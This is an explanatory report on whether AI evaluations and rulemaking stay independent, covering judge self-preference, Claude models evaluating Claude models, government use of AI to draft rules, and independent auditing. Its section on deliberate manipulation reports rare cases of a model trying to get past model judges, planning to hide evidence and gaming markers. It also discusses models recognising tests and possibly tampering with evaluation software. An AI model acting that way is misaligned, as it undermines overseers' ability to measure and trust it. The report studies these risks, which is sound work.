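Using a different judge may not solve the problem either if the two models are related. In *Preference Leakage* (2025), Li and colleagues studied "student" models trained on text written by another model. Judges favoured students that had learned from the judge itself, a parent or descendant of the judge, or another model in the same family.

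Outsiders often can't tell which models are related in this way. Anthropic lists "synthetic data generated by other models" among Opus 4.8's training material but doesn't name those models. The seven models in the Silencer study were also less independent than they look, because two came from OpenAI and three belonged to Alibaba's Qwen family or were built on it.

Developers have since replaced the models in all of these experiments. Anthropic's own reports are a useful source on newer models because they describe in some detail how Claude models help evaluate other Claude models.

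### Claude Opus 4.6 repaired its own test software

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and acknowledged in the model's *System Card* (2026) that "the evaluation process itself increasingly relies on our models". Staff had used Opus 4.6 extensively "to debug its own evaluation infrastructure, analyze results, and fix issues under time pressure".

The company wrote that "a misaligned model could influence the very infrastructure designed to measure its capabilities". (A misaligned model pursues aims its developer did not intend.) It did not think this risk was significant for Opus 4.6. It believed that its usual training was unlikely to produce a model with dangerous and coherent aims of its own, and it had found no evidence of such aims in this one. It said it was monitoring the risk and developing ways to reduce it, but did not describe them in that part of the document.

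The second reason is partly circular. Anthropic used evaluations to look for bad aims, and the model had helped repair the software behind at least some of those evaluations. If the model had hidden something in that software, the evaluations might have missed it. The first reason doesn't depend on the software, but it is a general belief about how training works.

Tests by outsiders using their own software would avoid relying on a model to help test itself. Three outside groups examined Opus 4.6, but one of them, Apollo Research, gave no formal assessment because the model so often recognised that it was being tested.

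A model could also damage an evaluation by accident. Suppose a test of hacking ability keeps stopping because the model runs out of time, and the model tries to fix this by making the program skip any task that takes more than an hour. This would stop the error messages but also remove the hardest tasks, so the score would no longer measure what Anthropic thought it did. A human engineer could make the same mistake, but engineers usually understand the changes they write, whereas Anthropic warned that hurried teams "may accept code changes they don't fully understand".

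Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* reports that the forecaster Peter Wildeford listed the amount of evaluation done by Opus 4.6 and other Claude models among his main concerns. Mowshowitz thought the testing period was too short, but he would probably have accepted the release if Anthropic had tested the model properly. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing that it used Claude models in the evaluation, because outsiders would otherwise have had little chance of finding out.

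### Claude models also judged Claude Opus 4.8

Three months later, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.8 for unwanted aims and behaviour. It used Opus 4.7, the model's immediate predecessor, and Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, for much of this alignment assessment.

| Job | Model that did it |
|---|---|
| Summarising several hundred thousand records from training and rating how worrying they were | Opus 4.7 |
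| Running and scoring about 2,600 simulated sessions | Mythos Preview and a version of Opus 4.7 without safeguards |
| Scoring about 1,000 conversations against Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave | Opus 4.7 |
| Reviewing a near-final draft of the assessment | Mythos Preview |

In simulated sessions, the investigator model received a short description of a scenario, usually written by a person. It then played the user, made up the results of any tools that Opus 4.8 used, and could go back and try a different approach. Other sessions used real software on isolated computers instead.

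Critics objected that models from one family are likely to share blind spots, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. If two judges each miss 10% of dangerous conversations and their mistakes are independent, only 1% will get past both. If they always miss the same conversations, 10% will still get through. Anthropic reported that its two investigators generally agreed, which makes a fluke in one of them less likely but doesn't rule out a mistake that both make.

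Anthropic acknowledged that the constitution scores "may inherit [Opus 4.7's] biases" and that a model which reasons like its judge may get higher marks for that alone. It did not think this explained much of Opus 4.8's strong result, and referred to a separate test of self-preference, which checks whether a Claude judge gives work higher marks when told that Claude produced it. A judge could pass that test and still favour reasoning like its own, even when it isn't told who produced the work.

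The scores offer some evidence against simple self-preference. Opus 4.7 marked both its own conversations and those of Opus 4.8, and did not rate itself significantly higher on any of the 15 measures. All four models in the comparison were Claudes, so general favouritism towards the family could have made them all look better behaved than they were, with little effect on their order.

Tests judged by models from three developers were a better answer to the critics. Meridian Labs, a non-profit, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran 346 scenarios with an open-source tool called Petri. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro each scored every conversation. Claude Opus 4.8 did better than every other publicly available model on nearly all six measures.

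Two-thirds of each score therefore came from competitors' models, so favouritism by Claude alone probably doesn't explain the result. But Anthropic published only the average of the three judges' scores. Publishing them separately would have taken very little extra work and shown whether the Claude judge was more lenient than the other two. The tool also used about a quarter as many scenarios as Anthropic's own audit, and none of them involved real software.

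People also did some of the work. Anthropic's experts spent more than a hundred hours on the assessment and read hundreds or thousands of conversations. The UK institute ran its own tests on an early version of Opus 4.8 and found no case of the model sabotaging safety research unprompted.

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview access to many of its internal discussions and asked whether the draft assessment was a fair summary of them. The model called it "broadly accurate and candid" and suggested several improvements. One was to admit more clearly that no evaluation specifically tested whether Opus 4.8 was gaming its training. Anthropic agreed that it would ideally have better measurements of this.

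The model could compare the draft with what staff had been saying in private, which few outside reviewers can do. But it could find only worries that someone had written down. In an initial attempt, it also found the review Claude had written for Opus 4.7 and produced a very similar one, so Anthropic told it not to look at previous reviews.

Anthropic has continued to use the simulated sessions. Anthropic later called Claude Opus 5 its "most aligned model to date" on that audit.

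### Tests that models can recognise

Another problem with model-written tests, separate from favouritism, is that models can often tell them from real use. Anthropic showed Opus 4.8 records of simulated sessions and of real use, and asked it to score how likely each one was to be an artificial test. The scores clearly separated most kinds of simulated session from real use. Anthropic thought the likely cause was subtle, hard-to-remove clues in the style and storytelling of model-written text. The UK institute found that Opus 4.8 could tell real records from artificial copies of the same tasks with 79% accuracy, compared with 68% for Opus 4.7.

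If a model behaves better when it notices a test, clues in the questions that reveal the test will make it look safer than it is, even if the judge is fair. Using a judge from another developer wouldn't remove those clues. Opus 4.8 had more trouble distinguishing test sessions from ordinary use when they were built around real records, but Anthropic cautioned that a malicious model could pretend not to see the difference.

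### Is there evidence of deliberate manipulation?

Self-bias requires no intention, since GPT-4.1 can give its own translation a higher mark because the wording is familiar, much as a teacher may prefer essays that sound like her own. The evidence for this kind of bias is good. Xu and colleagues found it in three leading models of 2025, and Yuan and colleagues found it in a different group of models with a different method.

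There is some evidence, on a small scale, of models deliberately manipulating evaluations, meaning that they change a test or its marks to get a particular result. While monitoring its internal use of Opus 4.8, Anthropic found very rare attempts to get past model judges. In one case, the model decided that a judge was wrong to reject its work and planned to hide the evidence behind the rejection. Anthropic also found that in about 0.1% of training episodes, Opus 4.8 reasoned about satisfying the marker in ways that departed from the purpose of the task.

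In these cases the model was trying to get work accepted. Nobody has shown that a Claude model altered an evaluation to make itself or a later model look safer. Anthropic's monitoring found no sign that Opus 4.8 had deliberately underperformed on a test or carried out a long-term deception. This is reassuring, but a Claude model did much of the reading of the training records, and a model that hid its intentions well would leave few signs.

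The two problems also need different remedies. Mixing judges from several developers can reduce favouritism, as mixing question writers did in the Silencer study, but it would not help against a hidden change in the software that passes answers to those judges. Catching such a change requires somebody who understands the code to read the changes before the test runs. Anthropic warned that hurried teams might skip this step.

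## Are AI systems drafting the laws that govern AI?

Officials have begun to use AI models to draft rules on subjects from transport to housing. Far fewer documented cases involve a model helping to write rules about AI. These cases include three legislative texts from 2023, a draft policy that South Africa withdrew in 2026, and comments from Claude models on the document that sets out how Claude should behave. None of the government texts is known to have taken effect.

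### The US Transportation Department's plan to use Gemini

In December 2025, more than 100 employees of the US Department of Transportation watched a demonstration of the department's version of Google's Gemini. In January 2026, ProPublica reported on the event, drawing on records and interviews with six staff members. One attendee recalled the presenter saying that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations.

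The presenter asked the audience for a topic and typed in some keywords. Gemini produced something that looked like a notice of proposed rulemaking, the document in which an American agency announces a planned rule and explains why. One staff member said it seemed to lack the rule itself, the text that would go into the Code of Federal Regulations.

The department's main reason for the plan was speed. Its general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told a meeting in January that a rule should go from idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days. The work can otherwise take months or years. He thought Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes to produce a draft. "We don't need the perfect rule on XYZ," he said, according to meeting notes. "We want good enough." The 30-day target matters more than the 20-minute one because it limits the time staff have to look for mistakes in the draft.

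Some staff were alarmed and said that writing rules requires knowledge of the subject, the statutes and the case law, and that errors in transport rules could injure or kill people. The presenter reportedly dismissed much of the explanatory text in these documents as "word salad" and expected employees to catch any errors. Mike Horton, a former acting chief AI officer at the department who left before the plan existed, compared it to having a high-school intern write the rules. The department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since President Trump returned to office, including more than 100 lawyers. Those losses make automated drafting more attractive but leave fewer people to check the drafts.

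A staff member told ProPublica that the department had already used AI to draft one Federal Aviation Administration rule, which it had not yet published. No regulation in force is publicly known to have been drafted by Gemini. In August 2026, the Society of Environmental Journalists' *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* reported that several agencies were using or testing AI in rulemaking, mainly to handle public comments.

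The Transportation Department also regulates automated vehicles, so its plan could lead to an AI model drafting rules about AI. Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles* reports that in June 2026 the department proposed dropping the brake-pedal requirement for highly automated cars. The department is also planning a rule on how to assess the safety of automated driving systems. There is no public evidence that Gemini drafted either rule. If it had, the department would have a conflict of interest to explain, because Alphabet owns both Google, which makes Gemini, and the robotaxi company Waymo.

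### A plan to repeal half of all federal rules

A few months earlier, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting unit that Elon Musk had led, proposed using AI to remove rules. The Washington Post obtained a presentation dated 1 July 2025, and beSpacific's *DOGE builds AI tool to cut 50 percent of federal regulations* reproduces part of the Post's report. DOGE wanted a tool to review about 200,000 federal regulations and find those the law no longer required. It expected to cut about 100,000 regulations.

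According to the presentation, the tool had already completed "decisions on 1,083 regulatory sections" at the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) in under two weeks. Checking each section for half an hour would have taken staff about 540 hours, or seven people working full time for two weeks. A decision can be to keep a rule, but The Daily Beast's *DOGE Goons Use AI to Delete Hundreds of Federal Regulations* treated the figure as a count of deleted rules. The same article quoted a staff member at an agency that had tested the tool, who said it made several errors.

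Documents describe SweetREX, a DOGE tool that its team pitched to HUD that summer. The model would recommend keeping, deleting or partly deleting each rule, lawyers would review its suggestions, and agency staff would make the final decision. But staff received instructions that "the proposed regulatory eliminations are the default case", according to FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD*, and anyone who disagreed had to record a reason in a spreadsheet. Keeping a rule therefore took staff more work than deleting it, which would push a busy official towards accepting the model's suggestion.

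DOGE claimed that SweetREX would cut rulemaking time by at least 90%. It estimated that people took about 36 hours to review 100,000 public comments, and that the tool would reduce this to 2.4 hours. If 36 hours is total staff time, each comment gets 1.3 seconds. Many comments on federal rules are copies of the same letter, so not all of them need close reading, but a former Labor Department employee told FedScoop that the work often took weeks. A baseline that is too low would understate the time saved, but it would also suggest that DOGE didn't know how much reading it was proposing to automate.

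It isn't clear whether HUD changed any rule because of SweetREX. A person familiar with the documents told FedScoop that neither the documents nor the government's official record of rules would show this.

### Texts about AI that a model helped write

In January 2023, Massachusetts state senator Barry Finegold introduced a bill that, according to its title, ChatGPT had helped draft. The bill, which did not pass, would have regulated large generative models, including ChatGPT, by requiring companies to register with the state attorney general and assess risks. That same month, US Representative Ted Lieu introduced a nonbinding resolution, written by ChatGPT, that urged Congress to focus on AI. In May 2023, Costa Rican legislator Vanessa Castro introduced a bill after asking ChatGPT to act as a lawyer familiar with the country's constitution and write an AI law.

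All three sponsors publicised what they had done, which they did largely for its novelty. But Ramiro Rosário, a city councillor in Porto Alegre, Brazil, did not reveal that ChatGPT had written his ordinance on the cost of replacing stolen water meters until after the council had unanimously passed it in 2023. A legislator could likewise introduce an AI-written clause about AI without disclosing its origin, so the public record may be incomplete.

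The South African case is more serious because it involved a national government's own policy. The communications department published a draft national AI policy for comment on 10 April 2026. The news outlet News24 then found that several of the draft's academic sources did not exist. According to DLA Piper's *Withdrawal of South Africa draft AI policy* (2026), at least 10% of the academic references were invented, while ITWeb (2026) reported up to six.

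Solly Malatsi, the communications minister, withdrew the draft on 26 April. He said the "most plausible explanation" was that AI-generated citations had been included without proper verification, according to *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026) by SAnews, the government's news agency. This accounts for the references, but it doesn't establish whether a model also wrote any of the policy's proposals.

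The department suspended two officials while it investigated. It had hoped to publish a new draft for comment in January 2027, but the public will not see one before March (Whitehead, 2026, *South Africans Won’t See Redrafted AI Policy Before March 2027, Official Says*). The delay caused by a few unchecked references will therefore exceed ten months.

Developers have also consulted models about the documents that govern the models' behavior. When Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026, it said that it had asked earlier Claude models for feedback and that several had contributed. People at the company were the main authors. Claude models also score other Claude models against the constitution, so they have had a part in both writing and applying it.

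Anthropic trains Claude on its constitution, so it does not treat Claude's approval of the document as strong evidence that the text is right. A model can still help find contradictions and ambiguous phrases, because a person can check those independently.

### What US law requires of an agency's reasoning

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a federal agency that wants to make a binding rule must generally publish a proposal, invite comments, answer the significant ones and explain its final decision. Anyone the rule harms can challenge it in court, and a judge can set it aside as "arbitrary and capricious". Ascher (2026), in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*, quotes the Supreme Court's test, under which a rule fails if the agency

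- relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider;
- entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem;
- gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence; or
- reached a conclusion too implausible to put down to expertise or a difference of opinion.

That test comes from *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm*, a 1983 case about car safety. The Transportation Department had repealed a requirement for new cars to have either airbags or automatic seat belts. It reasoned that manufacturers would mostly install belts that owners could detach, so the requirement might save few lives. The Court ruled that the department should at least have considered requiring airbags. Under the ruling, an agency must justify a repeal as carefully as a new rule, and an AI model's recommendation would not be a justification.

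The law doesn't forbid an official from using a model, just as it doesn't forbid her from using a junior colleague's draft. It is less clear how much of the thinking she has to do herself. Ascher, a lawyer at the policy group Governing for Impact, argues that an agency breaks the law if it merely rubber-stamps or proofreads a model's output. The courts have long insisted that responsibility for a policy decision "remains with the agency rather than the computer". But Ascher acknowledges that nobody has tested the argument against modern AI models.

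The Act doesn't apply to Congress or state legislatures, so a senator who introduces a bill that ChatGPT wrote doesn't have to give a reason for any clause in it.

### How strong is the evidence for each risk?

Governments have already made errors by using AI to draft official documents. *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) had listed five cases by June 2026 of AI-generated text or citations in official or quasi-official documents. *Court Tells HHS To Stop Using AI To Cite Fake Studies* (Techdirt, 2026) reports that a US judge temporarily blocked the federal health department's new conditions for teenage pregnancy prevention grants. He found that two of seven cited articles appeared to be entirely made up and that three others did not exist in the journals named. The case concerned the terms of grants, not a regulation, and the judge inferred the use of AI from the pattern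 of mistakes, which he called "a hallmark of AI-generated citations".

Invented references are the easiest of a model's errors to catch because anyone can look them up. Only an expert would notice that a draft misreads a statute or omits an exception, so the known cases are probably not representative of the errors models make.

An AI model drafting a rule may make policy choices that it can't reliably explain, though this risk is mostly theoretical so far. Suppose an official asks a model for a rule on reporting AI accidents, and it writes that companies must report "serious" ones within 72 hours. Both "serious" and "72 hours" are policy choices. A human drafter could say where they came from, but a model asked to do so will write a plausible justification that may have had nothing to do with how it produced the clause. If the official puts that justification in the published rule, the public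 will read reasons that nobody at the agency had.

Public Citizen, a campaign group that opposes any use of AI in rulemaking, argues in *Don't Believe the Hype* (Skerry, 2026) that officials often have to weigh benefits nobody can quantify, such as clean air, and that this takes moral judgement, which models lack. Someone who doubts that models lack moral judgement could still want an elected government to make these choices.

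Outsiders may not find out that a model was involved. The National Student Legal Defense Network, an American legal group, sued the Education Department in October 2025 to learn how much it had used AI in rulemaking. The group believes the department used a model to review and answer public comments.

Agencies that use the same AI model to draft rules could end up with similar rules. Researchers have measured this effect in other kinds of writing, but its importance for rules is still conjecture. In a 2024 experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser, people who received story ideas from an AI model wrote stories that readers rated more highly, but the stories were more alike than those of people working unaided. SweetREX's developer said that the tool ran mainly on Gemini, according to beSpacific's *A DOGE AI Tool Called SweetREX Is Coming*, and the Transportation Department chose Gemini too.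 If Gemini tends to leave out a particular safeguard, both departments could leave it out.

Some uniformity is welcome, since companies find it easier to follow rules that use the same terms. Human drafters also copy one another, as they did with the state chatbot bills, but officials who copy another state's clause usually know they are doing it.

**Text that favours AI or the model's maker.** Experiments have found that models can favour AI and can favour their own makers, but the tasks were not very similar to drafting laws. In the best-known study of favouritism towards AI, published in 2025, Walter Laurito and colleagues gave models pairs of products, scientific papers or films, with one item in each pair described by a person and the other by a model. The models chose the item with the AI-written description more often than human research assistants did. The comparison with humans helps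 rule out the possibility that the AI-written descriptions were simply better. But there were only 13 assistants, and developers have since replaced the models tested.

The most direct implication for rulemaking is that an agency asking a model to pick out the most persuasive public comments might give an advantage to people and companies who used AI to write theirs. Nobody in the study judged policy arguments, so this is a guess.

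DarkBench, a 2025 benchmark by Esben Kran and colleagues, tested whether AI models favour their own developers. Some of its 660 prompts asked for comparisons or recommendations in which a model could promote its developer's products. The researchers concluded that some models were explicitly designed to do so. Their data support the finding that some models favoured their developers, but a model's answers can't show what its designers intended. AI models also scored the answers, and their scoring can be biased.

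Even a slight slant in a draft could matter, because it can influence the person using the draft. In 2023 Maurice Jakesch and colleagues had about 1,500 people write about whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. They were more likely to argue for that side, and in a survey afterwards their own opinions had moved towards it. Because the researchers chose the bias, the experiment measures how a biased tool affects its user, not how biased ordinary models are.

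None of these studies asked a model to write a rule about AI. A direct test would have models from several developers draft the same rule, then have experts judge how much each draft would require of each developer, without knowing which model wrote it. The Massachusetts bill suggests that ChatGPT would write restrictions on its own maker when asked. It is harder to know how strict a rule a model would write if a neutral request left that open.

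### The case for letting officials use models

Rulemaking is slow, and delay can leave the public unprotected. Models can summarise research, explain technical concepts, find weaknesses in a proposal and improve its prose. The National Academy of Public Administration expects that software that tags regulatory text by meaning will help officials find duplicate rules and review old ones, and help the public find the parts of a proposal that affect them.

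A second essay by Ascher, *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026), proposes treating a model like a diligent junior employee whose work a manager must always review. An agency should use one only where checking the answer takes less effort than doing the work. For example, a lawyer can readily check a model's claim that a rule is consistent with one particular judgment, but to check that it is consistent with all relevant judgments, she would have to redo the research.

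Comment summaries are a borderline case, because only someone who has read all the comments can be sure that the model missed nothing important. Ascher suggests trying the model on old rulemakings whose comments staff have already read, and comparing the results. Agencies would also have to limit a model's output to what their staff can review, which is hard to reconcile with Zerzan's hope, in the same January meeting, of "flooding the zone".

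Skerry thinks that checking the model's work would usually take longer than having experts assemble the evidence themselves, because staff would have to verify every source it used and look for anything it had missed. She is probably right about a complete rule drafted in 20 minutes from a few keywords. Her argument is weaker for smaller jobs, such as rewording a paragraph that the official already understands.

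Models might also make some lawmakers less dependent on lobbyists. An understaffed state legislator who could get a competent first draft from a model would need a company's lawyers less, and could ask the model to look for loopholes in any text they sent her. That would be a clear gain on most subjects, but for a bill about AI, her draft would come from a product of one of the companies she wanted to regulate.

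## What has kept testers independent of those they test?

Somebody has to check whether companies follow a rule, whoever writes it, and the checker often depends on the company for money, access or information. The strongest evidence on how to reduce this dependence comes from a trial of pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that four economists and the state's pollution regulator changed how auditors worked at about half of a group of factories, chosen at random, for two years and left auditing at the rest unchanged.

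### Why Gujarat's auditors reported clean factories

Since 1996, Gujarat's High Court had required highly polluting factories to submit a yearly audit. Each factory chose and paid its own audit firm, which visited three times a year, for about a day each time, and measured the pollutants in the factory's wastewater and chimney smoke.

The system had safeguards on paper. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, they could not audit the same factory for more than three years running, and the regulator could strike them off for false reports. But factories paid only about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while proper measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors can't have taken all the readings they reported.

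The economists had engineering colleges measure the same pollutants at the same places. Auditors had reported that 93% of factories were within the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, and that 73% were between three-quarters of the limit and the limit. The colleges found only 19% in that range and 59% over the limit. An auditor who invents a number has good reason to choose one just under the limit, which passes without looking suspiciously low.

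### Four changes at once

The trial covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. For 233 of them, the economists and the regulator made four changes:

1. A lottery assigned each factory an auditor, which it had to use.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and leave a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning.
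4. From the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

At the other factories, the colleges found 56% of readings within the limits, but auditors had reported about 85%, which means they wrongly reported roughly 29 readings in every 100 as within the limits. The new system cut that by about 80%, to around 5 in 100. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the factories in the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

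Factories under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's, or about a fifth of the typical spread between readings. Nearly all of the difference was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of the difference. When the economists capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11, although they had evidence that those readings were genuine.

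The share of readings within the limits barely rose, because the dirtiest factories, which had the most to fear, made most of the cuts in pollution. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where it found pollution at over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was below 1.5 times the limit. So honest audits changed behaviour only where the regulator was likely to act on them.

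### What the trial could not separate

The economists tested the four changes as a package because they had too few factories to test each one alone. When the accuracy bonus began, reported pollution under the new system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the comparison group, which is some evidence that the bonus had an effect. But every auditor in the new system got the bonus at the same time, so something else could have caused the jump.

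For the rest, Duflo and colleagues rely mostly on reasoning. They argue that an auditor could just keep a higher fee if nobody checked the readings, and that if factories could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable despite the checks. Both points are plausible, but the trial did not test what would happen if a government copied only one part of the reform, such as the central fund.

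Two years is also a short time, and the colleges might eventually collude with the auditors they check. The economists estimated the cost at about $1,300 per factory and the benefits at $7,300, but called the figures "far from definitive".

Industry had resisted even the old audits. According to 3ie (2019), a research funder that supported the trial, industry representatives asked the court to reconsider the judgment that created the scheme, arguing without success that the regulator never followed up on the reports. The regulator extended the reform across the state in 2015, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Factories now pay a fixed price, and software assigns the auditors, so officials can't use the assignments to favour a factory.

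### Testing software on faces its makers have never seen

Even an honest auditor can get a misleading result if the company has prepared for the exact test. A held-out test prevents this by hiding its questions from the developers whose systems it measures. NIST, the American standards agency, has long run such tests for face recognition. Its 2006 evaluation used photographs that developers had not seen, which *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) 2006* calls "sequestered data".

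Developers send NIST their finished face recognition software, and NIST runs it on its own computers. The rules forbid the software to learn from the test images or contact any server (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions*, 2019). If NIST catches a program trying to make a connection, it stops all of that organisation's tests and deletes the organisation's reports. NIST lets each developer submit software only once every four months, partly to limit how fast developers can tune their products to the test. It still applies that limit to its main tests.

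Companies that enter NIST's face recognition test can't hide a bad result. Under NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021), the agency publishes every result with the organisation's name, and a company can withdraw unnoticed only before NIST receives its software. Meta, by contrast, could test 27 versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and publish only the best. If a company sent NIST three equally good programs in a year and advertised the best result, luck would raise that result by about 0.85 standard deviations, compared with 2.00 for the best of 27. Customers could also look up the company's other two results.

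However, the agreement does not require the software to be for sale. A company could submit a version too slow or expensive to sell and use its score to advertise a different one.

Companies can also decline to take part in NIST's tests. Biometric Update's *Little overlap between NIST facial recognition testing leaders and U.S. government providers* reported that IBM and Amazon were selling face recognition to American police without having taken part. Amazon explained that it could not separate its technology from its cloud platform. Buyers put some pressure on companies to enter. An executive at the technology company NEC said federal agencies always check with NIST before buying.

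Hidden questions also need replacing. In August 2025 NIST suspended its face and iris tests until 8 September to upgrade its computers and bring in new data, according to Biometric Update's *NIST face, iris biometric tests on hold for system upgrade*.

Measuring a fault reliably doesn't fix it. NIST publishes error rates for different population groups, and Singal (2026), in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, found that the gaps remained in September's results even as the ranking of companies changed. However, NIST can make its entry requirements stricter. In October it began requiring newcomers to its database-search test to reach a minimum accuracy at the simpler task of comparing two photographs (Singal, *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation*, 2026).

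### A contest whose answers are not yet public

Since 1994, biologists have held a contest every two years to predict the shapes of proteins, called the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP). A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds up, and working out its shape in a laboratory can take months or years. The organisers ask laboratories that are about to publish a protein's shape to share the sequence of molecules in its chain. Contestants submit predictions, and assessors compare them with the laboratories' results. In 2024, more than 100 groups submitted over 120,000 predictions for more than 150 targets.

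The rules in CASP's *17th Community Wide Experiment on the Critical Assessment of Techniques* also bar assessors from competing in the parts of the contest they judge, and bar contestants from contacting assessors directly. Assessors may add new measures, but where possible they also score the entries by the previous contest's criteria, so that everyone can see what difference the new measures made.

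CASP benefits developers with good products. When DeepMind's AlphaFold2 made predictions far more accurate in 2020, other scientists had strong reason to believe the result because DeepMind had neither chosen the proteins nor marked its own work. CASP can also show that claims are exaggerated. Some people had declared that deep learning had solved the structures of RNA and DNA, but in the 2024 contest and a follow-up challenge, these methods were usually no better than older ones.

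Developers have some influence. John Jumper of Google DeepMind, who led the work on AlphaFold2, sits on CASP's scientific advisory board. He could affect which kinds of problem the contest emphasises, but his colleagues still wouldn't know the shape of a protein that another laboratory is studying. The supply of targets is a bigger limitation, because the organisers can use only the structures that laboratories happen to be solving and agree to share.

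AI benchmarks can borrow this method when the answers will become known later. Forecasting contests do this, and Epoch AI's set of unsolved mathematical conjectures is similar. Many safety questions, such as whether a model would have deceived its developer or helped a terrorist, won't be settled that way.

### How private questions leak

Most AI benchmark makers who want a held-out test have to write questions and keep them secret. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers, wrote more than 1,000 school mathematics problems to match a popular public benchmark. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems than on the public ones, although the leading models' scores hardly dropped.

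A secret test question becomes less secret once it is used. NIST runs the developer's software on its own computers, but AI evaluators usually have to send their questions to the developer's servers because the developer won't hand over the model. The developer could then pay experts to answer the questions it has received. It can promise to delete the questions, but the evaluator has little way to check that it did.

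ARC Prize keeps separate sets of hidden tasks. It uses a "semi-private" set for commercial models that run on their developers' servers, and reserves a fully private set for contest entries that run without an internet connection. This protects the fully private tasks, but the models most people use are never given the most secure test.

Scores also leak information about the test. A developer that tests one version of a model after another can keep whatever changes raised the score, even if it never sees a question. NIST's four-month rule slows this down. Such a rule would be harder to apply to general AI models, because developers release new ones so often that a four-month wait could leave customers without a score for the model on sale.

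Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. Anyone could inspect the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, so OpenAI was able to show that some were faulty, while the errors in FrontierMath's hidden problems remained until Epoch AI corrected them. A benchmark with hidden questions therefore needs outside reviewers who agree to keep the questions secret, and each added reviewer increases the risk of a leak.

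### Who pays AI's evaluators, and who can turn them away?

Governments and non-profits can't answer every question about a dangerous model with benchmarks, so they also investigate models directly. Four of these bodies have tried to avoid relying on developers' money, but they depend on developers in other ways.

| | Who pays | What it needs from developers | Who decides what the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
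| UK AI Security Institute | Taxpayers | Voluntary access to unreleased models | The institute, which withholds commercially sensitive and security details |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Taxpayers | Voluntary access to unreleased models | The centre, within its agreements with developers |
| METR | Donors | Access to models, staff and internal records | METR, but developers can often require approval or redactions |
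| AVERI | Donors, including employees of AI companies | Free use of models, and agreement to be audited | AVERI, for its own research |

A developer can turn away any of the four testers. When METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. Anthropic also had some control over what METR published about it in 2026. METR refuses to take fees, which removes one reason to please a developer, but it still has a reason to please developers to keep its access.

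Government evaluators have more secure funding, but governments also have interests. In 2025 the American centre published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, and found them less capable and less secure than the American models it used for comparison. It did not need DeepSeek's permission to test the models because anyone can download them. The findings may well be right, but the centre's job also includes defending American companies abroad, so customers of a rival company might reasonably want a second evaluation from someone else.

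The EU has gone further on access. Article 92 of the AI Act lets the AI Office demand access to a general-purpose model and evaluate it, or appoint independent experts to do so. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This removes the developer's veto over access, but the AI Office still needs people who can evaluate the model.

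AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, is a think tank that aims to make outside audits normal. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, launched it in January 2026 on the principle that AI companies shouldn't "grade their own homework", as Fortune reported in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026). It accepts credits for using developers' models but no cash from the companies themselves, according to TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026).

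AVERI had raised $7.5 million by its launch, some of it from AI company employees who, Brundage told The Decoder, "know where the bodies are buried". These donors may know best why audits are needed, but some may also own shares in the companies being audited. AVERI would be wise to ask donors whether they do and publish the answers.

AVERI hopes that business customers and insurers will demand audits even if governments don't. An insurer has more reason than a developer to hire a strict auditor, because the insurer pays if the audit misses something. But insurers cap their payouts. If a policy covers losses up to $1 billion, a $100 billion disaster costs the insurer no more than a $1 billion one, so the insurer has little reason to pay for an audit that looks for risks of the larger one.

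### Few auditors and even fewer clients

Gujarat's lottery worked partly because the state had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial. Far fewer organisations can test whether an advanced AI model shows signs of deception or can help someone make biological weapons. The EU's code of practice allows for this shortage. It generally calls for outside evaluation of the most advanced models, but excuses a developer that has searched early and found nobody qualified. Many of the specialists who can do this testing have worked for a developer, as Brundage has, or may want to.

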